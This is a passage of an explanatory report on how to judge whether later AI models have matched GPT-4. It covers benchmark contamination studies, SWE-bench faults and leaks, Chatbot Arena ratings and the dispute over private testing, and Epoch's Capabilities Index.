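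OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its report. It also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set, and advised readers to treat the model's 92.0% score as falling between a few-shot result and a result from full fine-tuning on the benchmark. A model that was not trained on GSM8K is therefore at a disadvantage in this comparison, even if GPT-4 never saw the test questions.

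### How did a small model reach GPT-4's scores?

In November 2023, Yang and colleagues at the Berkeley-based research group LMSYS showed how much undetected contamination could raise a rival model's scores. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 paraphrase each test question, and paraphrase it again if a standard detector matched the result to the original. For instance, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". For programming problems, they changed the names and coding style or translated the solution into another programming language.

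They then fine-tuned small open-weight models from Meta on the paraphrases and tested them on the original questions. The 13-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on paraphrases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |

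On MMLU, the model scored half a point below GPT-4, so whether it matched GPT-4 depends on how a match is defined. It scored 89.9% when the researchers paraphrased the questions but not the answer options. Training on a Chinese translation of both gave 80.9%, so most of the gain remained despite the change of language. Translation helped less with code. CodeLlama scored only 48.2% on HumanEval after training on versions in the programming language C.

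These models were not as capable as GPT-4, but their scores alone could not have shown that. The experiment exposed a gap in at least one forecasting question. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* set its threshold at GPT-4's 86.4% and had no other published criterion. A commenter pointed out that a 13-billion-parameter model had technically already reached this score through contamination, and asked whether such a result would count. The question's creator wrote that the question was meant to be about malicious use and the spread of powerful models, but a model that has memorised one exam does little to advance either.

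Yang and colleagues also compared ways of detecting the paraphrases. They scored each method by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the method catches most contaminated pairs and raises few false alarms. Searching for shared runs of ten words scored 0 on the paraphrases, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected paraphrases that such a search would miss. Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning numerically, worked well on English paraphrases but often failed on translations, and the right similarity cut-off varied by subject. The best method used embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test question, then used GPT-4 to judge whether any was a version of it. This method scored at least 0.94 on the MMLU subjects they tried, but it requires access to the training data, so only a closed model's developer can use it to check that model.

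When they applied this method to real datasets, they found versions of 31 HumanEval problems, or 18.9%, in a small part of The Stack, a public collection of code. An overlap of that size could change which model scores higher. A model that would solve 60% of HumanEval unaided but has memorised the answers to all 31 problems would score 60 + 18.9 × 0.4, or 67.6%, just above GPT-4's 67.0%. That is an upper limit, because a model doesn't memorise all its training data. MMLU had much less overlap with the two fine-tuning datasets they checked, about 0.5% in each.

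The experiment shows how much contamination can inflate scores, but it is poor evidence of how much real models have gained from it. The researchers trained their MMLU models only on paraphrased test questions, repeating the set 16 times. In ordinary training, a leaked question may appear once or twice among billions of documents.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tests a more realistic level of contamination. The researchers searched part of the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items with the same meaning as benchmark questions, and estimated their rate at about 4 in 10,000. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen on data with artificial duplicates mixed in at that rate. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions whose duplicates the models had not seen. Training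 on similar items that were not duplicates did not raise scores. If this holds for other benchmarks, rare paraphrases could decide many close comparisons. However, the result covers only one benchmark, and the duplicates were added in fine-tuning, which may affect scores more than the same text would in pre-training.

### GSM1k: how much do scores fall on new questions?

Researchers can estimate the gain from contamination without seeing the training data by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

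The method works only if the two tests are equally hard, because a harder test would also lower scores. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to produce new ones that took a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then dropped 170 of those so that answer sizes matched those in GSM8K.

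Annotators had trouble telling GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When 19 of them tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a drop at almost every size. But the leading models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

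On this benchmark, at least, contamination could not have produced most of a leading model's score, but it could still have had a small effect. For a model that scores around 90% on both tests, a gap of up to about 2.3 points could be chance, and if the new test were slightly easier, it would hide part of a real drop. A finding of "no sign of overfitting" is therefore compatible with contamination having raised the score by a point or two, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

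Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have cleaned the training data better, or the models may reason well enough to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them before. They favour the second because Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model at the time, was the company's only model without a drop, and they doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small drop means that contamination had little effect on the score, not that the training data was clean.

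A drop in score doesn't prove that questions leaked either. If memorisation were the only cause, the models with the largest drops would also be the most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues found only a loose relationship (0.36, which their paper gives both as a rank correlation and as its square). One of the models with the largest drops was unlikely to reproduce the test, while the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar training data or by keeping whichever version scores best on it.

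A different method gave a similar result for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and changed details such as the names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 95.0% to 91.7%. Results for GPT-4o are only indirect evidence about the GPT-4 of March 2023.

### SWE-bench: leaked solutions and faulty tests

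The arithmetic results may not apply to newer benchmarks, which use long tasks from real work. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, contains 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. The projects are public, so the original repairs are public too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes two separate problems, one of which is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another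 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

The other problem is leaked solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for hints.

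A test that rejects correct repairs lowers every model's score, while a leaked solution raises the scores of models trained on it. The two problems also interact, because a model that has only the description must guess the unstated function name, but one that has memorized the repair can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning named, from memory, the software version that introduced a required but unstated setting.

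This complicates any comparison between GPT-4 and a current model on this benchmark. GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, so it can have seen few of the repairs made after that, while a current model may have seen all of them. Some of the newer model's lead could therefore come from having more recent training data. OpenAI's examples prove that the models had seen some solutions, but not how many. OpenAI also did not estimate how much the leaks raised scores.

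When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it also has to stop models from looking up the answers during the test. It runs them without internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. Neither step helps if a model learned the fix in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because its probes had found fewer and milder leaks there, with no model reproducing a complete repair. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents under human supervision flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

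A benchmark with little contamination can still measure capability poorly. The faults in SWE-bench Pro are mainly in the tasks and tests, and they don't all lower scores. Some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or leaks.

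### What do the remedies cost?

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep the questions private, and some of GPT-4's published results were already measured this way. Its published HellaSwag score of 95.3% is for questions that the benchmark's developers keep secret. GPT-4 scored 95.6% on the public questions, which OpenAI had removed from its training data, so there is no sign of a gain from leaks.

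The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Researchers could find the errors in MMLU's answer key and the faults in SWE-bench because the questions were public. Private tests are also expensive. GSM1k's developers commissioned 2,108 problems to get 1,205, and those required only school arithmetic. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI pays experts to write the tasks and trained reviewers to grade the answers, an approach it calls "resource-intensive".

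A private test also becomes less private with use, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies do not usually train on such data, but they kept a few finished problems out of GSM1k in case of a leak. If a later model does much better on GSM1k than on those problems, the test has probably leaked. They also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Publication lets others check the work, but the questions can then enter training data.

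Yang and colleagues proposed fresh exams that each model takes only once, such as the weekly contests on the programming site Codeforces. A model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training data was collected. But this protection lasts only until developers train the next models, and each new exam may be harder or easier than the last, so raw scores from different exams are not comparable. Codeforces deals with this by rating participants against one another. OpenAI used ten recent contests with no detected contamination to calculate a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, below the 5th percentile of human competitors. GPT-4 solved no problems in roughly half of OpenAI's simulated contests, so the rating is a low and unreliable bar.

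Rewriting old questions is the easiest option, since a program can fill a template with new numbers as often as needed. But the new questions cover only a narrow range of problems, and a model that has memorised the solution pattern may still do well on them. Rewriting can also change the difficulty. One GSM-Symbolic variant adds an irrelevant detail to each question, and GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on it. The drop shows that the model is easily distracted, but it is not evidence that the model had memorised the originals.

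All three remedies are hard to apply when GPT-4 is the reference version, because new questions require a new GPT-4 score and nobody can run the March 2023 snapshot any more. The benchmarks with published GPT-4 scores are mostly old and public, so they are the ones competing models are most likely to have trained on. Testing GPT-4 on many private questions before OpenAI retired it would have avoided this. GSM1k is one of the few tests for which researchers did something similar, but they queried the closed models between April and July 2024, when OpenAI already offered several versions of GPT-4.

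Evaluators can partly address this by estimating how much contamination raised the new model's score, which doesn't require GPT-4. Suppose the new model scores 93% on GSM8K, just above GPT-4's 92%, but 87% on new problems of the same difficulty. Familiarity with the benchmark has raised its score by about 6 points, so the evidence that it matches GPT-4 on school arithmetic is much weaker than its published score suggests. GPT-4's own gain remains uncertain, especially since OpenAI trained it on part of GSM8K's training set. If the new model scores about the same on both sets, GPT-4's 92% is still a usable threshold, although a one-point lead would be too small to rely on.

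## Can head-to-head votes decide whether a model matches GPT-4?

A test without fixed questions gives a model much less to memorise. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which LMSYS opened in spring 2023, works this way. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

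Head-to-head votes need no answer key, so they can compare two poems or two pieces of advice as easily as two solutions to an arithmetic problem. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026.

### How votes become ratings

Many pairs of models meet rarely or never, so counting wins is not enough to rank them. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Arena then rescales the strengths into ratings. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, A's expected win rate is

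1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 20 points, 10^(−20/400) is about 0.891, so the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/1.891, or 52.9%. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and the expected win rate is 64.0%. A model 20 points behind GPT-4 would still win about 47 votes in 100, and few users would notice the difference. If the two models were compared directly and nobody voted for a tie, a 52.9% win rate would pass the usual 95% test only after nearly 1,200 votes, while a 64% win rate would pass after about 50.

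The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would change none of its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to the others on the same leaderboard. GPT-4 was rated 1274 on Arena in May 2023, when the site had 13 models. Its March 2023 version was rated 1201 in December 2023 and 1185 the following spring, although that version had not changed. A threshold for GPT-4's level would be better based on the gap between the new model and a named GPT-4 version on the same day's leaderboard than on a fixed rating such as 1274.

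### Voters preferred the older GPT-4

LMSYS at first combined the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When it separated them that December, the March version led by 49 Elo points, which gives it an expected win rate of 57% against the June version. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) offered three possible explanations: the voters or their prompts changed after June, the March version benefited from never meeting newer models, or users really preferred it. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

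The choice of version mattered the following March, when LMSYS announced that Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, had reached "GPT-4 level by our user preference" (quoted in TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*). The ratings below come from Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, and the win rates come from the formula. Haiku's rating was 1179.

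| Reference version | Rating | Haiku's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 1251 | 39.8% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1185 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1158 | 53.0% |

Haiku scored above the June version of GPT-4, slightly below the March version and well below GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS's claim is true if "GPT-4" means the June version, or if scoring six points below the March version still counts as matching it.

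### Willison's count of models above GPT-4

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, has made the clearest public use of this measure. At the end of 2023, he wrote that no other laboratory had produced anything better than GPT-4. A year later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. He identified the first as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

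This claim is clear because it specifies the reference version, the yardstick and the date, and a model matches if it ranks higher on the leaderboard. But it is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI is one of the 18 organisations, so there were 17 rivals. An organisation counts even if its model's lead is small enough to be luck. The count also doesn't show how many organisations could build such a model from scratch, since some models on the leaderboard are modified versions of others. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron, for example, is based on Meta's Llama. And the leaderboard measures only what users prefer in a chat, which Willison acknowledged by calling it a "vibes-based" evaluation.

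The count can also change later. Willison's list includes Cohere, but every 2024 Cohere model on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard ranks below the March GPT-4. The only Cohere model above it came out in March 2025. Since Willison's count, Arena has collected millions of votes and changed its statistical method, either of which could have reversed a close ranking.

### Is GPT-4 still on the leaderboard?

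Arena still ranks several versions of GPT-4, although OpenAI has shut most of them down. Their places among the 427 models on 22 November 2026 were:

| Version | Rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 236 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 251 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 264 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 284 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 307 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 318 |

The leader was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rating of 1,527. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1,305, ranked above the March GPT-4, so Gemini led that version of GPT-4 by at least 222 points. By the formula, Gemini should win at least 78% of the votes between the two.

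Voters have never compared the two models directly, because OpenAI shut down the March version before Google released Gemini 4. The estimate instead relies on a chain of comparisons in which voters compared GPT-4 with models from 2023 and 2024, some of those with later models, and so on. Each link is sound only if voters' preferences and prompts stay similar enough over time, and they have changed at least somewhat. In May 2026, for example, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the prompts in those chats as longer, harder and more often about code.

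Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models stay stable even when voters become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained after controlling for prompt type. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

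This is a reason to compare models head-to-head rather than ask users whether they are satisfied. A model that pleased as many people in 2024 as GPT-4 did in 2023 was probably better than GPT-4, because users' standards had risen. However, the study covers only 16 months, and the chain from GPT-4 to Gemini 4 spans more than three years.

### Do voters reward long answers?

Voters see how an answer looks as well as what it says. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two. Their method, called style control, adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is

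(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The program estimates how much each feature, such as length, raises an answer's chance of winning, whichever model wrote it. A model's style-controlled rating is its strength after adjusting for these effects.

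Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The adjusted ranking may not be the correct one. Some answers are longer because they are better, for instance when they explain the steps of a solution, and style control may remove part of that advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials to settle it. Arena now publishes its text rankings both with and without style control, so anyone who claims a model has matched GPT-4 there should say which ranking they used.

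Length is a bigger problem when a language model does the judging. In the AlpacaEval test, a strong model such as GPT-4 compares a new model's answers to a fixed set of instructions with those of a reference model. The score is the share of comparisons that the new model wins, so 50% means it matches the reference model. This is much faster and cheaper than collecting human votes, but the judge tends to pick longer answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. A later version, length-controlled AlpacaEval, uses a statistical model of how length affects the judge's choices to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval's second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model, so scoring 50% on it is harder than matching the GPT-4 of March 2023.

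Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar test with 500 prompts, does use the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its reference. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, where 0.5 is a draw, the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.68 and the first GPT-4o scores 0.67. Testers can still compare models with the March version, even though it is no longer available, because they need only its saved answers. But the judge in those results was also a GPT-4 model, and a replacement judge might have different preferences.

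It's also unclear how much a judge's preferences reveal about a model's ability. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between language-model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of the judged models' performance.

### The dispute over private testing

The most serious criticism of Chatbot Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025), which found that a few companies had been testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

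Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues also argued that the site favoured large companies in other ways. It showed their models to voters more often, which gave the companies more data to train on. It had also stopped using 205 of 243 models without explanation, while officially marking only 47 as retired (The Decoder). Removing models can weaken the chain of comparisons that links old models to new ones.

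The critics were not neutral. Their study began when they submitted Aya Expanse, Cohere's open-weight model, and noticed that voters saw it less often than its closed competitors. That is a reason to check their figures, and Arena's operators disputed several of them in Arena's published response:

- **The gain from private testing.** The operators said that the study's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.
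- **The gain from Arena's data.** The study reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%. The operators pointed out that this result came from Arena-Hard, which has a language model as its judge.
- **Open models.** The study put their share at 8.8%. The operators said it was 40.9%, and that the study had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.
- **Equal access.** The operators said that any developer could test private variants, and that they had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025.

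The operators' figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would on average be rated 2.2 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high. With 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, the standard error is larger, and the highest-rated of 27 variants would gain about 22 points, as much as Haiku's lead over the June GPT-4. Private testing therefore can't explain a lead of 100 points, but it could decide whether a model narrowly matches GPT-4.

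Another problem is that a leaderboard score can belong to a model that the public cannot download. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models below it (*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*). The version on the leaderboard was not the one that Meta had released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the released version. In November 2026 it ranked 260th, below the first GPT-4o, which was already 11 months old when Llama 4 came out. New votes would not have corrected the original score, because voters did like the customised model.

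Arena has since changed its rules. In July 2025, it revised how it calculates the extra weight it already gave to pairs of models that met less often. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site now publishes a list of retired models. If a developer lets Arena users try a model early and then releases a different one, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Developers can still test as many private variants as the site has room for, and Arena shares the resulting conversations with them. These rules deal with lucky scores and mismatched versions, but developers can still tune a model to voters' tastes. The operators see nothing wrong with that, because they regard a model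 that people prefer as a better model.

### When is a vote the right test?

Whether head-to-head votes can decide if a model matches GPT-4 depends on why someone wants to know. In each vote, a person writes a prompt and chooses which of two answers they prefer. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English, the average prompt was 95 tokens, and most conversations ended after one exchange. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments. But voters don't have to check whether an answer is correct, and many can't when the question is outside their knowledge.

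A company that wants to replace GPT-4 in a general chatbot with a cheaper model mostly needs to know which model users prefer. If its users are similar to Arena's, a model within 20 points of GPT-4 should satisfy almost as many of them. A hospital or a software company has less reason to rely on the ratings, because its prompts differ from Arena's and an appealing mistake could have serious consequences. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities also has less reason to rely on them. A model that knows less chemistry than GPT-4 could match it on Arena by being friendlier and formatting its answers better, while a model that knows more could lose votes because it is terse.

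## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale with GPT-4 on it?

Head-to-head votes measure what people prefer. Few single benchmarks can compare GPT-4 with today's leading models, because the old ones are saturated and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 often has no score on the harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around these problems by combining results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number at 41 benchmarks in June 2026.

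### Comparing students who sat different exams

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Suppose Ana scores 80% on one exam and Ben scores 60% on another. Ben could still be the better student, because his exam may have been harder. A third student, Carla, sat both exams and scored 70% on Ana's and 40% on Ben's, so Ben's was probably a good deal harder. If the two exams spread students out equally, then under the equation below Ana would have scored about 53% on Ben's exam, so Ben is probably the stronger student. Carla's scores alone are weak evidence, since she may have had a bad day, but each additional student who sat both exams makes the comparison more reliable.

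The index treats models like students and benchmarks like exams. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, but the models released between them connect the old benchmarks to the new ones. Arena's ratings rely on a similar chain, but use people's votes instead of fixed questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The equation that connects them is

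expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

Two benchmarks show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a capability score of 126.2 in September 2026. For WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × (126.2 − 145.4), or −1.536. Since e^1.536 is about 4.65, GPT-4's expected score is 1/(1 + 4.65), or 18%. The table gives this result and others; the last two rows are Epoch's own figures.

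| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 18% | 2% |
| 131.2 (five points higher) | 24% | 5% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 on the scale from one at 150 very well, but it hardly separates GPT-4 from a model five points better. A benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 126 would separate those two easily, with an expected score of 51% for GPT-4 and 75% for the better model. GPT-4's place on the scale therefore depends mostly on benchmarks that were moderately hard for models of its time.

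### How Epoch fits the scores

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a program estimates them all together by searching for values that make the recorded benchmark scores plausible. It uses only those scores, not a model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it.

Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve, so the statistical model gives each benchmark its own amount of noise. The noise is largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores are typically ten percentage points off when the expected score is 50%, they would typically be six points off when it is 90%.

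The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score means nothing on its own, and the scale has no maximum. If new results made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look stronger, its score would stay at 130 and the scores of non-anchor models would change instead.

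Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics for the fit. The program starts with wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, then produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the benchmark scores. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these sets. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values, so its capability has a 90% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The two anchors have no interval because every other model is measured relative to them.

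A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after adjustment to a common scale. If the model qualifies, its scores outside this range are still used in the fit, but they don't count towards the four. This makes it harder for an old model to qualify on saturated tests. For example, GPT-4's launch scores of 95.3% on HellaSwag and 92.0% on GSM8K would not count.

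### Where GPT-4 is on the scale

Epoch AI's newest full published table uses data from 1 September 2026 and contains seven versions of GPT-4. Its intervals come from an earlier method, the bootstrap, in which Epoch refitted the index to randomly redrawn data 500 times and recorded how much the scores varied.

| Version | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
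| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 126.0 | 120.9 to 127.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |

The June 2023 version scores 4.3 points below the March version, a bigger gap than between the March version and any version after June. Arena's voters also preferred the March version, so the order may be right. But the size of the gap is doubtful because the two scores are based partly on different tests. For example, Epoch has a GPQA Diamond result only for the June version. If the March version's score is based more on OpenAI's launch results, some of its lead could come from OpenAI's choice of prompts and tests.

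The March version's interval is also more than nine points wide. Its upper end is just above 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the best score among models without extended reasoning rose about six points a year from GPT-4 to early 2025. At that rate, the interval covers about a year and a half of progress.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top in February 2024. The top model has changed 17 times since then, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

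GPT-4's long lead is good evidence that it was unusually strong for its time, but the date the lead ended is uncertain. In the September table, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4. With a gap that small, either model is about equally likely to be the stronger one, and a small revision to the scores could extend GPT-4's lead by a few weeks.

### When did an open-weight model first reach GPT-4?

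Answering this question from the September table requires choosing a reference version and a matching rule. The table below applies five possible rules to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. "Estimate" means the ECI score itself.

| Matching rule | First match for the March 2023 version | First match for the June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| The two models' intervals overlap | Mixtral 8x22B, 17 April 2024 | Llama 2-70B, 18 July 2023 |
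| The new model's interval reaches GPT-4's estimate | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B, 17 April 2024 |
| The new model's estimate is at least as high as GPT-4's | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 | Llama 3-70B, 18 April 2024 |
| The new model's whole interval is above GPT-4's estimate | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 |
| The new model's whole interval is above GPT-4's whole interval | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 |

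The answers for when open models caught up with GPT-4 range from July 2023 to January 2025, although they all use the same data from the same index on the same day. Two people may therefore disagree by a year about the date while agreeing on every score.

The simplest rule is to compare the estimates, and by that rule an open-weight model first passed the March version of GPT-4 in July 2024. That model, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 129.0, which also put it above both versions of GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o. No earlier open-weight model had beaten any of these four. Llama 3.1-405B led the first GPT-4o by only 0.2 points and trailed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by less than 0.1. Qwen2.5-72B passed that version in September 2024 by an even smaller margin.

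A small change in the estimates would also move the July date. Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, scored 0.9 points below the March GPT-4. If GPT-4's estimate fell by that much and nothing else changed, the first match would come more than six weeks earlier.

All these dates could be too early, because developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate its capability. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Contamination could have the same effect.

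### Why overlapping intervals are a crude test

Judging two models by whether their intervals overlap can mislead, both when overlap is taken to mean they are equal and when a gap is taken to mean they differ.

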